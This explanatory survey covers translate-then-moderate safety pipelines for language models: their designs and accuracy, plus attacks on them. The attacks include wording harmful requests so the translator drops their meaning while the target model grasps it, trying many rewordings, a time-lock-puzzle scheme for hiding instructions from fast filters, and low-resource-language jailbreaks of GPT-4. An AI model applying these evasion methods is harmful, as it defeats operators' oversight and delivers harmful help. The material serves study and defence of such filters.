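# Adversarial attacks on translate-then-moderate pipelines for language models

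## What is a translate-then-moderate pipeline, and why build one?

A translate-then-moderate pipeline is a safety filter that translates text into English and then classifies the translation as safe or unsafe. Operators can put such a filter on a social platform or in front of a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot. Users write in many languages, but most software that recognises harmful text works best in English. The filter therefore uses English as the pivot, the common language in which it classifies every message.

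Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, but some inputs, called jailbreaks, still get a forbidden answer out of a model. Operators therefore add a guard, a separate classifier that labels a prompt or a response safe or unsafe. The model that answers the user, and that the guard protects, is the target model. The usual measure of an attack is its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful, on-topic answer. If an attacker sends 200 harmful requests and gets such an answer to 30 of them, the rate is 15%. A request that gets past the guard does not count as a success if the target model refuses it or produces gibberish.

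### One message from start to finish

Suppose a gardener asks a chatbot, in Spanish, "¿Cómo mato las malas hierbas sin dañar los rosales?" (How do I kill the weeds without harming the rosebushes?)

The language identifier first labels the message as Spanish. A router then uses the label to send English text straight to the guard and everything else to the translator. *X-Guard* (Upadhayay and Behzadan, 2025) describes a working research system with this design. The translator may be a dedicated machine translation system or a general language model instructed to translate. Either way, it should return something close to the English sentence above.

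The guard gives the English text a score, typically between 0 and 1, and the operator picks a threshold above which text is blocked. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, gives an example in which its toxicity classifier scores one text low and two others at 0.73 and 0.98. A threshold of 0.5 would block both high-scoring texts, while 0.8 would block only the one that scored 0.98.

Our gardener used the words "kill" and "harming", so the score may be a little higher than it would be for a question about watering. If it is above the threshold, the gardener gets an error message instead of advice. This is a false positive, where the guard blocks harmless text. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but lets more harmful text through. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes an open guard model, reports false positives and missed harm separately for each language. One reason to do this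 is that a guard can learn to give text a higher unsafe score just because it is in a non-Latin script. Translating into English first largely removes this problem, because the guard receives English whatever alphabet the user typed in.

If the score is low enough, the target model gets the message and writes an answer. Many systems then run a second check on the answer. When the answer is in Spanish and the guard handles only English, this check requires another translation, called back-translation here.

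Any of these parts can also break. The translator might time out or return an empty string, so the operator has to decide in advance whether the system will then let the text through (failing open) or hold it back (failing closed).

### Who reads which text

The walk-through skipped a detail: which version of the message does the target model receive? There are two ways to wire it.

```
SIDE-BRANCH ARRANGEMENT
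Spanish message --> translator --> English guard --> allow or block
Spanish message --> (if allowed) target model --> Spanish answer

IN-LINE ARRANGEMENT
Spanish message --> translator --> English guard --> (if allowed) target model
English answer  --> translator --> Spanish answer
```

In the side-branch arrangement, only the guard uses the translation. The target model receives the gardener's original Spanish, which benefits the gardener because no nuance is lost in translation. But the guard checks a different text from the one the target model answers, so its approval is reliable only to the extent that the two texts mean the same thing.

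With the in-line arrangement, the guard and the target model receive the same English translation, so if the translator drops half of the message, neither receives that half. The drawback is that honest users get answers to the translated question, even if the translation is wrong. For example, if "malas hierbas" (weeds) is translated as "bad herbs", the gardener could get advice on removing basil.

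### The case for translating

Guards do better in English mainly because developers train and test them in English. *SEALGuard* (2025), which concerns guards for Southeast Asian languages, describes the typical failure, in which a guard blocks an unsafe English prompt but passes the same prompt in a less widely studied language. *CultureGuard* (2025) gives a fairly clean measurement of the gap by comparing two guards with the same underlying model. The one with English training data averaged 64.22 across languages, and the one with multilingual training data averaged 81.69. *HaloGuard 1.0* attributes this kind of weakness to a lack of practice, since the model can reason across languages but has never had to apply its distinction between safe and unsafe content in them.

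This evidence is a good reason not to give untranslated Thai text to an English guard. But it also suggests that more training data would close much of the gap without a translator. Native multilingual guards, which classify text in its original language, take this approach.

The main reason to translate is to save labour. Training a guard takes labelled examples, which don't exist for many languages. The shortage is worst in low-resource languages, those with little text available for training models of any kind. With an English pivot, the operator maintains one guard and one threshold, and an improvement to the guard applies to every language at once. AWS makes this argument to social platforms, saying they can use its translation service, which covers more than 70 languages and variants, instead of designing a workflow for each language.

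Sometimes translation is necessary because the classifier accepts only English, as is the case for AWS's toxicity detection, according to AWS's *DetectToxicContent*. Google Cloud's text moderation service returns a prediction for any language, but Google says it cannot verify the quality of predictions for languages outside its list of supported languages. This is arguably more awkward than an English-only restriction, because a score for an unsupported language looks like any other score.

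*A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) acknowledges that translation pipelines can be competitive because English detectors are comparatively mature. It also reports that errors carry through the pipeline and meanings shift, especially in dialects, in text that mixes languages, and in languages that pack a lot of grammar into each word. A translator can also add toxicity that the original lacked or obscure toxicity that was there.

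### How well it works on ordinary posts

Bell, Sánchez and colleagues (2025), in *Translate, then Detect*, tested whether the benefits outweigh the losses. They built 27 pipelines from five translation systems and nine toxicity classifiers, and ran them on 17 languages. They used ten public datasets of posts written by real people and labeled for toxicity by human annotators.

The translators were GPT-4o, two small open models (Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B), Meta's dedicated translation model NLLB, and a copy of the Llama model with extra training in translation. Eight of the nine classifiers were traditional ones, compact language models fine-tuned on labelled toxic text. The ninth was Llama 3.1 8B, prompted to judge whether a text is toxic.

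To compare pipelines without choosing a threshold for each, Bell and colleagues used a measure called AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Imagine sliding the threshold from the strictest setting to the loosest. At each setting, note the true positive rate (TPR), which is the share of toxic posts that the pipeline flags, and the false positive rate (FPR), the share of harmless posts that it flags. Plot one against the other and take the area under the curve:

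AUC = ∫₀¹ TPR d(FPR)

AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic post gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. A perfect pipeline has an AUC of 1, and one that scores posts at random has an AUC of 0.5.

The main comparison covers the situation most operators are in, where nobody has trained a classifier on the kind of text they need to moderate. The alternative to translating is an off-the-shelf classifier used outside its training distribution, such as one trained on French social media posts and applied to French video comments. Translation did better in 13 of the 16 languages where this comparison was possible. It raised the AUC from 0.64 to 0.85 in Ukrainian and from 0.69 to 0.79 in Portuguese. In Arabic the direct classifier did better, at 0.92 against 0.89 for translation.

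Four of translation's 13 wins are among six languages (Hebrew, Hindi, Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu) in which both methods scored below 0.5, which is worse than guessing. A Telugu pipeline that improves from 0.43 to 0.49 is still not useful. Five of the six languages share a single dataset, so the low scores may come from its posts or labels rather than from the languages. Without these six, translation wins in nine of the remaining ten, which is a higher share but over fewer languages.

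The comparison also has a selection effect that favors translation, because Bell and colleagues compared the best translation pipeline with the best direct classifier for each language, and there were more pipelines to choose from. As a partial check, they fixed the classifier and varied only the translator, and translation still did better in 12 of 16 cases.

The results are closer when translation pipelines are compared with specialist classifiers, which were trained on data from the same source as the test posts. Seven languages had such a classifier, and translation beat it in Amharic, German and Turkish. In German, translation scored 0.82 against the specialist's 0.81, while in Russian the specialist won by 0.97 to 0.90. Winning in three out of seven languages is respectable, given that the translation pipelines had not trained on data from that source.

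Unfortunately, translation tends to help least in the languages with the least data. Bell and colleagues fixed one English classifier and one multilingual classifier, then plotted the benefit of translating against the amount of web text available in each language. The benefit grew with the amount of text for all four translators in that analysis. It also grew with translation quality, and both factors affected NLLB more than they affected the language models. The shortage of data that leads people to use translation also makes the translation poor, and Bell and colleagues warn that the method could widen the gap between well-resourced and poorly resourced languages. Amharic is a slight exception. It had the least web text of the 17 languages, but its best translation pipeline reached 0.99.

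In this test, traditional classifiers on translated text slightly outperformed the Llama judge across all languages, and did better in six of the seven low-resource languages. Translating the text first also improved the judge's results in six of those seven. But the judge was one small model from 2024 with one short prompt, so the results are very weak evidence of how a current frontier model would perform.

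### Translators that refuse

Bell and colleagues ran into a problem that older translation software did not have: a language model with safety training sometimes refuses to translate a toxic post. The refusals affect exactly the texts that most need moderation. If the pipeline passes a refusal along as the translation, the classifier receives a polite, non-toxic English sentence about being unable to help. Unless the operator has built in a check for refusals, the pipeline fails open, meaning it lets the original post through.

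To measure how often this happened, they ran every translation through a refusal detector and counted those with a refusal probability above 0.95. Thai had by far the highest rate with the standard Llama 3.1 8B. The detector's reliability varied by language. Human annotators confirmed every flagged refusal they checked in Thai and German, but only 40% of those in the Levantine Arabic sample.

Extra training on translation data lowered the refusal rate in every language. The retrained model produced a valid translation every time in the sample annotators checked. The retraining also raised the AUC in 11 of the 17 languages, mostly well-resourced ones. Detection got worse in some low-resource languages, so an operator cannot assume that a model that follows translation instructions more reliably will also improve moderation.

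### What the test leaves out

Nobody in this experiment was trying to beat the pipeline. The posts came from social media and discussion pages, and most were written by people being hostile to one another. Some writers may have disguised a slur to get past a forum's word filter, but none had watched a translation pipeline respond and adjusted their wording accordingly. An attacker can do that, and needs only one version to work. AUC is poorly suited to detecting this weakness because it averages over pairs of posts, so a small family of texts that the pipeline always gets wrong would barely change it.

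Detecting toxicity is also different from detecting harmful intent. A polite request for help with a weapon contains no insult, so a classifier trained on abusive comments is unlikely to flag it. The results of Bell and colleagues therefore support translation as a sensible baseline for moderating everyday abuse, but they don't establish that it protects a language model from someone who wants to misuse it.

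### Pipelines in use

Public documentation shows companies using translation around their filters, though often in a different order from the walk-through. The clearest example is AWS's guidance for social platforms, which gives two steps for moderating plain text, first translating it and then analysing it. This is a translate-then-moderate pipeline, but it handles posts between people and has no target model behind it. For language models, AWS sells a separate guard that takes several languages directly. AWS's *Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists English, French and Spanish for the guard's classic tier and many more languages for another tier.

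The business software company SAP puts the translator after the filter. SAP's *Exploring Use Cases for the Orchestration Service* gives the example of a German customer's email asking for help with notification settings. The system masks the customer's email address, a content filter scans the German prompt, and a translator then turns it into English for the target model. This reverses the side-branch arrangement, since the guard checks the original and the target model receives the translation. On the way back, a filter checks the English answer before the translator turns it into German, so no filter checks the German text the customer sees.

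Other companies translate content to help human reviewers. Alibaba Cloud's moderation service detects the language, applies a model for it, and returns an English translation of flagged content. Moderation API, a smaller vendor, offers moderators a translation that deliberately keeps slurs and euphemisms intact, on the grounds that moderation decisions usually depend on them.

ServiceNow, which sells software for running company help desks, comes closest to the in-line arrangement. Its *Multilingual service for Now Assist* describes a feature called Dynamic Translation. When a user writes in Slovenian, the service translates the message into English, the language model answers in English, and the service translates the answer back. The company is moving away from this method. According to a ServiceNow community post, the platform has historically relied on converting queries into English,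 which can cause "semantic drift". An FAQ from ServiceNow (2024), updated in November 2025, recommends letting the model handle the user's language natively. Where both methods are switched on, native handling takes precedence, and Dynamic Translation is the fallback for languages the model does not support.

ServiceNow also has a guard that, according to the company's *Now Assist Guardian*, checks inputs and outputs for offensive content and for attempts to override the model's instructions. By default it logs what it finds, and an administrator can set it to block the content too. Ashley Snyder, a ServiceNow employee, writes that the guard runs in parallel with the language model to save time. Blocking therefore means withholding the answer, since the model has already received the request. She gives false positives as one reason for letting customers choose their guardrails.

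As of the third quarter of 2025, the guard supported nine languages and regional variants, not including Slovenian. For the Slovenian user, the guard therefore receives either an English translation or text in an unsupported language. ServiceNow's documentation does not specify which, so an outsider cannot tell whether the guard and the model receive the same text. Product pages like these also don't show how many chatbots have an English guard behind a translator.

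## When does a harmful request get through?

In the side-branch arrangement, the guard checks a translation while the target model answers the original. A harmful request gets through this arrangement only if the guard labels the translation safe, the target model recovers the harmful meaning from the original text, and the model answers instead of refusing.

The attacker needs a comprehension mismatch, where the target model recovers a meaning that the translator or the guard does not. Honest users cause these mismatches too. If the translator turns the gardener's "malas hierbas" into "bad herbs", the guard checks a question about herbs while the target model, which receives the original Spanish, answers one about weeds. This does no damage because both questions are harmless. An attacker looks for a harmful text that the translator turns into a harmless one.

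### Losing the meaning or keeping it

An attacker can write a request that the translator will mistranslate, so that the English version loses the harmful meaning. The guard correctly passes the English version, and the target model responds to the original. This attack would work even if the guard classified every English text correctly.

Other attacks use text meant to survive translation. The harmful meaning is preserved in English, but the guard still passes it, perhaps because the wording is unlike anything in its training data. Such a text would often get past the same guard if the attacker had written it in English, so it is hard to attribute the failure to the translation step. The error is a capability failure if the guard never recovered the harmful content, and a policy failure if the guard recovered it and still returned "safe".

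### A formula for the risk

Consider one language and one kind of harmful request, and define five probabilities:

- m is the chance that the target model understands the harmful request in the original.
- t is the chance that the translator keeps the harmful sense.
- d is the chance that the guard flags a faithful translation.
- f is the chance that the guard flags a garbled translation, one that has lost the harmful sense.
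- r is the chance that the target model refuses a request it has understood.

The guard flags a share td of requests after a faithful translation and a share (1 − t)f after a garbled one. Everything else passes. Multiplying by the chance that the model understands and the chance that it does not refuse gives

P(success) = m(1 − td − (1 − t)f)(1 − r)

The three languages below and their figures are invented. The guard is the same for all three, with d = 0.95 and f = 0.05, and the model never refuses, so r = 0.

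| Language | m | t | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both components handle it well | 0.98 | 0.97 | about 7.5% |
| The model handles it much better than the translator | 0.80 | 0.50 | 40% |
| Neither component handles it well | 0.15 | 0.10 | about 13% |

The risk is highest in languages that the model understands but the translator handles poorly. In the second row, the guard flags 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.5 of the requests, and the model understands 0.8 of the rest, which gives a success rate of 0.4. The third language has a far worse translator, and the guard passes 86% of the harmful requests written in it, but the attacker succeeds less often because the model usually doesn't understand the request.

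Assuming a refusal rate of zero is pessimistic. If the model refused 90% of the harmful requests it understood, every figure in the last column would be a tenth as large.

The middle factor of the formula also splits into the two kinds of attack:

1 − td − (1 − t)f = t(1 − d) + (1 − t)(1 − f)

The first term on the right covers requests that keep their harmful sense in translation and get past the guard. The second covers requests that lose their harmful sense in translation. In the first language, the terms are 0.0485 and 0.0285, so most of the requests that get through have been translated correctly. A better guard, with d = 0.99, would halve the success rate to about 3.7%. In the second language, the same improvement would only lower the success rate from 40% to 38.4%, because nearly all the requests that get through have already lost their harmful sense. Operators who retrain the English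 guard after a multilingual failure may therefore be working on the wrong component.

Matching the translator to the target model does not remove the risk either, because two equally good components can fail on different requests. If m = t and the guard is the same, the attack's success rate peaks at about 25%, when m and t are both about 0.53.

### When failures go together, and when an attacker pulls them apart

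Both the formula and that last calculation assume that the model's failures are independent of the translator's. This is probably too pessimistic for ordinary text. A misspelled word or a rare dialect term tends to confuse both components, especially if they learned from much the same web pages, so the model is more likely to fail on a text when the translator does.

To see how much this matters, let q be the chance that both components recover the harmful sense. The success rate becomes

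P(success) = (q(1 − d) + (m − q)(1 − f))(1 − r)

If the translator and the model fail independently, q = mt, which is 0.4 for the second language. If they fail on the same texts as often as possible, the model understands everything that the translator gets right, so q = 0.5 and the success rate drops from 40% to 31%. If their failures overlap as little as possible, q = 0.3 and the rate rises to 49%. So for a fixed collection of texts with these values of m and t, assuming independence puts the success rate off by at most nine percentage points.

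However, attackers can try different wordings and keep only those that the model understands and the translator garbles. If the model always understands a text and the translator always garbles it, the chance of success before accounting for refusals is 95%, whatever the averages for the language.

Repeated attempts also improve the attacker's odds. At a 7.5% success rate, ten independent attempts give a 54% chance that at least one works. But those ten attempts would set off about nine flags, so an operator who counts flags per account has a fair chance of noticing.

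### An older version of the problem

Security engineers met this problem long before chatbots. In *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, Ptacek and Newsham (1998) studied network intrusion detection systems, which search a copy of network traffic for signs of an attack. Data crosses a network in small packets, which the receiving computer reassembles. The detection system has to reassemble them too, but it can only predict how the computer will treat each packet.

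Suppose a monitor searches for the word ATTACK. The attacker sends the word one letter at a time and adds an X in a packet that the monitor accepts but the receiving computer rejects. The monitor assembles ATXTACK and finds no match, while the computer assembles ATTACK. Ptacek and Newsham called this insertion. They used the term evasion for the reverse, in which the attacker puts part of the message in packets that the computer accepts but the monitor discards. A stricter monitor is less vulnerable to insertion but more vulnerable to evasion.

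They tested four of the most popular commercial systems and found all of them vulnerable to both attacks. Some of the faults were easy to fix, such as a monitor that didn't verify checksums. Others couldn't be fixed within the monitor alone. When pieces of a packet overlapped, Windows NT 4.0 always kept the older data, while some other operating systems kept the newer data in certain cases. Without information about the computer's operating system, the monitor can't determine which message the computer assembled.

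A translate-then-moderate pipeline resembles a network monitor that inspects traffic bound for another computer. The translator and guard together act as the monitor, and the target model is the receiving computer. If the translator drops a clause, the guard misses text that the target model reads, which is similar to an evasion attack on a network monitor. If the translator adds harmless material, the guard reads text that the target model never receives, which is similar to an insertion attack. An ambiguous sentence resembles overlapping packet fragments, which different computers can reassemble differently, because the sentence alone doesn't determine which reading the target model will adopt.

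Researchers have since found the same weakness in many other systems. *CBCL* (2026), a paper on communication between software agents, cites "parser differential" attacks on X.509, the certificate system websites use to prove their identity. *Trust Boundary Semantic Gaps* (2026) describes the structure these cases share, in which one side assigns a meaning that doesn't match what the other requires or intends.

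The comparison has limits. Network protocols have written standards, so an engineer can list the points where a computer discards a packet and check that the monitor discards it too, but nobody can write such a list for slang. Ptacek and Newsham's monitors were also passive, so traffic kept flowing if an attacker crashed one. A moderation pipeline can fail closed by holding each message until the guard has finished. It can also give the guard and the target model the same text, as the in-line arrangement does.

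### Too little ability or too little time

A filter may lack the ability to understand something that the target model understands. For example, a translator that has never encountered a word will get it wrong however long it runs. In other cases, the filter could work out the meaning, but the operator has not given it enough computing time. Some gap in computing budget between the filter and the target model is normal, since operators want filters to be quick and cheap.

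Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, some source of adversarial prompts can make some language model produce harmful output without being detected by a fast filter. Specifically, no filter that runs much faster than the model can tell these adversarial prompts from the innocent ones.

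The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make and slow to solve. Ball and colleagues use a design from 1996, in which the solver has to compute

r^(2^T) mod n

where n is the product of two secret primes, p and q, and T sets the difficulty. (Ball and colleagues write it as a lower-case t.) As far as anyone knows, a solver without the primes has to square r and keep squaring, T times in a row, and extra processors don't help. Whoever made the puzzle knows the primes and can take a shortcut by first reducing the exponent modulo (p − 1)(q − 1).

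In outline, the construction works like this:

1. The adversary encrypts a harmful instruction, using the solution of a puzzle as the key. The puzzle and the encrypted instruction together look like a string of random bits.
2. A language model writes text by making random choices among possible next words. The adversary uses the string to make those choices while generating a prompt, so the prompt looks like any other innocent one.
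3. The target model works backwards from the prompt to the string, solves the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and follows it.
4. A filter without time for the squarings cannot detect that the prompt contains an instruction at all.

On innocent prompts, the constructed model almost always behaves exactly like an ordinary one, so normal testing would be unlikely to expose it.

The theorem assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved, and that the innocent prompts contain enough randomness to hide the string. It also assumes that the filter is "much faster" than the model, which means that the filter's running time grows more slowly than T^ε for some ε between 0 and 1, where T is the model's running time. A filter that takes a tenth of the model's time doesn't meet this condition, because a tenth of T eventually outgrows T^ε.

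The biggest limitation of Ball and colleagues' result is that they built the model to look for hidden puzzles and obey what it finds, and they concede that its behaviour may be contrived. They show that some models defeat every fast filter, but not that any model in use does. They argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have often turned into real ones, and cite the theft of more than $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts that had once seemed theoretical. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) reports that a weakness based on the guard's smaller computing budget does occur in unmodified commercial systems.

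Even so, the theorem has little bearing on ordinary translation. A mistranslated request contains no puzzle, and any bilingual reader could understand it. The translator may also be a language model as large as the target model. In that case the pipeline is not much faster than the target model and the theorem does not apply, but the translator could still make mistakes. A larger computing budget improves translation only if the translator has the knowledge to use it.

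Ball and colleagues also considered filters that rewrite a prompt before passing it on, as an in-line translator does. Their impossibility result for these filters covers only edits that a watermark, a hidden statistical mark in generated text, could survive. They note that fully provable watermarking has not yet been achieved. The ability gap is therefore the more pressing problem for the translation step, and its size depends partly on how much the target model understands.

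### How much target models understand

In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) provide some real values to compare with the invented ones. They gave ten language models 296 harmful requests in English and six other languages, four of them low-resource. Each request came with the address of a web page containing direct help with the harmful act. The model first decided whether to fetch the page and then wrote an answer.

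Separate tests measured whether the models correctly identified the goal of each request. The small models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), identified the goal of 99.2% of the English requests, but only between 10.0% and 48.4% of those in the four low-resource languages. The larger open models and the four commercial ones identified between 60.1% and 94.7%.

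These figures are rough estimates of m. Using them with the same guard as before and a hypothetical translator that keeps the harmful sense half of the time, the formula gives a success rate before refusals of 5% to 24% for the small models and 30% to 47% for the others. A model's safety depends more on the translator when the model understands the language better.

Refusal also varies with language. When a commercial model fetched the page, the share of harmful answers rose from 46.5% in English to 67.2% in the two higher-resource languages and 60.7% in the low-resource ones. In the small models, it fell from 64.3% in English to 58.4% and 52.7%, respectively. These rates are partly high because the model had a page of harmful help to draw on, so they are not estimates for a plain chatbot. The trends are more informative than the rates, because they show that as m falls, a small model produces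 less harm, while a commercial model still understands most requests and refuses less reliably.

A further comparison supports this reading. The commercial models fetched pages for 39.1% of harmful requests in English and 73.3% in one of the low-resource languages. A general tendency to fetch more pages in that language can't explain the increase, because the models fetched pages for about 95% of harmless requests in both languages.

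*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) looked for the cause inside three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. It reports that a pattern of internal activity that separates harmful from harmless prompts in high-resource languages still separates them in low-resource languages, even when the model fails to refuse. Removing the pattern reduced refusals, and adding it restored them in many low-resource settings. These findings can be consistent with the poor comprehension that Nawal and colleagues measured in small models, because detecting that a request is harmful in some way is easier than working out what it asks for. Whether or not the two results agree, m and r need to be measured separately.

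Measuring r is hard because it applies only to requests the model has understood. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) checked understanding by having Google's Gemini model restate prompts built from separately translated parts. Gemini recovered both the request and the operation in 70.4% of them. Restricting the analysis to recovered prompts changed the estimated effect of swapping the translated parts only slightly, from 5.3 percentage points to 4.6 for one language and 6.0 for another. The study treats this restricted analysis as a secondary check because translation affects understanding as well as refusal, and the recovered prompts are no longer the same population.

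### Safe because it did not understand

If a test counts only harmful answers, a model that cannot understand a language will look very safe in that language. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) call this "safety-by-failure" in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness and Safety Alignment in Multilingual Multi-Modal Large Language Models*. They tested three models that accept images and text, in up to 12 languages. PALO and PARROT got most of their multilingual training in the final stage, while Qwen3-VL had multilingual data throughout its training.

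In one experiment, each model received a plain black image and a harmful question in text. PALO and PARROT gave unsafe answers to between 24% and 33% of the questions in well-supported languages such as English and French. In the two languages PALO handled worst, its rates were 4% and 6%. Refusal rates were also low in those languages, so caution does not explain the lower rates of unsafe answers. The models instead described things that were not in the image, repeated filler text or wandered off the subject.

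Qwen3-VL showed the reverse pattern. Its unsafe rate was lowest in English, at 3%, and highest, at 16%, in one of the languages where PALO had seemed safest. Malik and colleagues conclude that Qwen3-VL's better comprehension exposed gaps in safety training that PALO's poor comprehension had hidden.

They also put the harmful words inside the image and asked the model to follow the instruction written there. PALO's unsafe rate reached 35% with English lettering but stayed between 0% and 4% in three languages with other scripts. The models again refused almost none of the requests with non-English lettering. When the accompanying question was in English and only the lettering was in another language, unsafe rates rose in several languages, as one would expect if the models had been failing to understand.

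The evidence that PALO and PARROT did not understand is strong, but the claim that Qwen3-VL has "genuine" safety across languages is less secure. With harmful words in the image, Qwen3-VL refused between 4% and 21% of the time and gave unsafe answers between 5% and 16% of the time. At least 63% of its responses were therefore neither refusals nor unsafe, and some of those may also be failures to understand. Another language model judged the responses, and Malik and colleagues acknowledge that its standards may differ between languages.

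Nawal and colleagues found the same problem with text alone. They audited harmless answers from the small models when the models were required to reply in one of the two higher-resource languages. Only 40.0% were real refusals. Another 51.5% either cited language difficulties or were unusable.

The instructions in *AfriGuard* (2026), a project on safety in African languages, give a low safety score to an answer that avoids harm only because it is incoherent or off the subject. *TukaBench* (2026), a test also for African languages, recommends reporting successful attacks and off-target answers together, because either figure can mislead on its own. The models it tested also gave more off-target answers to harmless prompts in African languages than in English, so at least some of these answers come from poor comprehension rather than caution.

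An operator loses this kind of safety when the target model improves. In the third imaginary language, the model understood 15% of requests, the translator kept the harmful sense of 10%, and attacks succeeded about 13% of the time. If the operator installs a new model that understands 80% and leaves the translator and guard alone, the success rate before refusals rises to about 69%. A test of the translator and guard would not reveal this increase, because neither has changed.

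## Do low-resource languages defeat the pipeline?

In low-resource languages, the target model may refuse harmful requests less often, and the translator may lose the harmful meaning before the text reaches the guard. The best-known experiments measure only the first problem, because they send translated requests to a language model with no guard in front of it. They show why an operator might want a pipeline without testing whether it would work.

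### GPT-4 in 2023

In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) used Google Translate to translate each of 520 harmful instructions from AdvBench, an English test set, into 12 languages. They sent the translations to GPT-4 and translated its answers back into English. Human annotators then recorded whether GPT-4 had engaged with the request, refused it or given an unclear answer.

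GPT-4 engaged with fewer than 1% of the requests in English. The other languages fall into three groups of four:

| Group | Success rate in a single language | Average of the four | Success in at least one of the four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-resource | 16% to 53% | 35% | 79% |
| Mid-resource | 2% to 13% | 8% | 22% |
| High-resource | 1% to 7% | 3% | 11% |

The last column counts a request as a success if GPT-4 engaged with it in any of the four languages. This combined rate can't be lower than the best single rate, because every request that worked in the best language already counts, and the other three languages can only add to the total. It also can't be higher than the sum of the four rates, which it would reach only if no request worked in more than one language:

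max(p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄) ≤ P(at least one) ≤ p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄

If success in one language told you nothing about success in another, the combined rate would be

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)

If success in each language were independent, the combined rate for the low-resource group would be 84%. The measured rate was slightly lower, at 79%, so the same requests tended somewhat to work in several languages. The combined rate applies to an attacker willing to try all four translations of each request. For someone who speaks one of these languages and uses only that one, the single-language rates are more relevant, and they average less than half the combined rate.

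Many answers were neither harmful nor refusals. In two of the low-resource languages, about two thirds of the answers were unclear, compared with at most 6% in each of the eight mid- and high-resource languages. Sometimes GPT-4 just identified the language and translated the request into English. Other times it repeated phrases or misread the request, for example by taking a computer "script" to be the script of a play. The two languages with the most unclear answers also had the lowest success rates in their group, so at least some of the apparent safety in those languages came from GPT-4's poor comprehension.

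A model can also engage with a harmful request without giving useful help. Yong and colleagues noticed that GPT-4's harmful answers to translated requests were less detailed than its answers to a well-known English jailbreak. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, which introduces a stricter scoring method, reports that compared with human judgments, existing ones significantly overstate how well jailbreaks work. This criticism applies only partly to Yong and colleagues, who used human annotators but had them judge engagement rather than usefulness.

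Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, found the same trend at lower rates. To build their MultiJail dataset, they had native speakers translate 315 harmful prompts into nine languages. ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 4.3% of the prompts in high-resource languages and 14.9% in low-resource ones. For GPT-4, the rates were 3.6% and 10.2%. ChatGPT gave an unsafe answer in at least one language to 44.8% of the prompts, and GPT-4 did so for 27.3%.

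The two studies' results may differ partly because they chose prompts and grouped languages differently. Deng and colleagues called a language low-resource if it made up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, and high-resource if it made up more than 1%. By that rule Arabic is medium-resource, but Yong and colleagues classed it as high-resource. "Low-resource" rates from different studies are therefore not directly comparable.

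### Do newer models refuse?

Translation alone now seems to be a much weaker attack on commercial models. In *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) found that single translated requests had become mostly ineffective, although they tested only translations that closely matched the original English when translated back.

Refusal rates are less reassuring. Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, sent 14 harmful requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, in English and four West African languages. The model refused about 90% in English but only 35% to 55% in the other languages. With 14 requests, a single answer changes the rate by about seven percentage points, so the ranking of the four languages means little. The drop from English is more credible because it appears in all four.

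These two results are compatible, because a model that doesn't refuse may still misunderstand the request or give an answer too vague to be useful. High refusal rates can be misleading too. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) reports that every model version it tested in Hausa had a very high refusal rate, including a base model that had received no safety tuning and couldn't write fluent Hausa.

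Nawal and colleagues judged the answers themselves and found that commercial models still produced more harm outside English after fetching a harmful web page. So the gap has probably narrowed since 2023 but not closed, and its size depends heavily on the model and what else it has access to.

### Looking for the refusal signal inside small models

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, investigated why refusals fail. Their dataset, LoDNA, adapts a set of English questions that a model should decline to answer into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers made two versions of each question. They corrected a Google Translate draft for the literal version, and rewrote the question the way people in their community would ask it for the localised version.

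Oppong and colleagues then examined open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. At each layer, a model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. They averaged the hidden states for harmful English prompts and subtracted the average for harmless ones. The result, r_en, is the English refusal direction, which is roughly the way that harm in a prompt shifts the model's internal state. They calculated the same difference, r_ℓ, for each of the other languages and measured how much of the English shift it retained:

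retained component = 100% × (r_en · r_ℓ) / (r_en · r_en)

A value of 100% means harmful prompts in the other language move the model as far along the English direction as harmful English prompts do. A value of 0% means they don't move it along that direction, and a negative value means they move it the opposite way.

The main results cover three models, Mistral, Llama and Qwen2.5, at one middle layer. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and language, the retained component was below 10% for both versions of the prompts, and it was often negative. The exception was Swahili in Llama, at about 27%. Very little of what these models learned about refusing in English appears along the same direction in the other languages.

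This is hard to reconcile with *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, which found that a pattern from high-resource languages still separated harmful from harmless prompts in low-resource ones. The two studies used different measures, which may explain some of the conflict. The retained component depends on the size of the average shift, but even a small shift can separate two groups of prompts if it is consistent enough.

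Oppong and colleagues go further and argue that the models represent the harmful concepts but fail to connect them to refusal. Their evidence, which is weaker, is that the literal and localised prompts produce very similar shifts, with a cosine similarity of 0.95 to 0.996, where 1 means the same direction. But a model that understood neither version of a question could also produce similar shifts for both. The calculation also subtracts the same harmless average from both versions, which may raise the similarity.

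The native speakers who read the models' answers found a lot of repetition, misreading and switching into other languages. In at least one clear case of the failure that Oppong and colleagues have in mind, Mistral understood a harmful request in Swahili and answered it fluently. It is much less certain how common such cases are. Oppong and colleagues also note that models of this size have no explicit safety training in African languages, so the results may not apply to larger commercial models.

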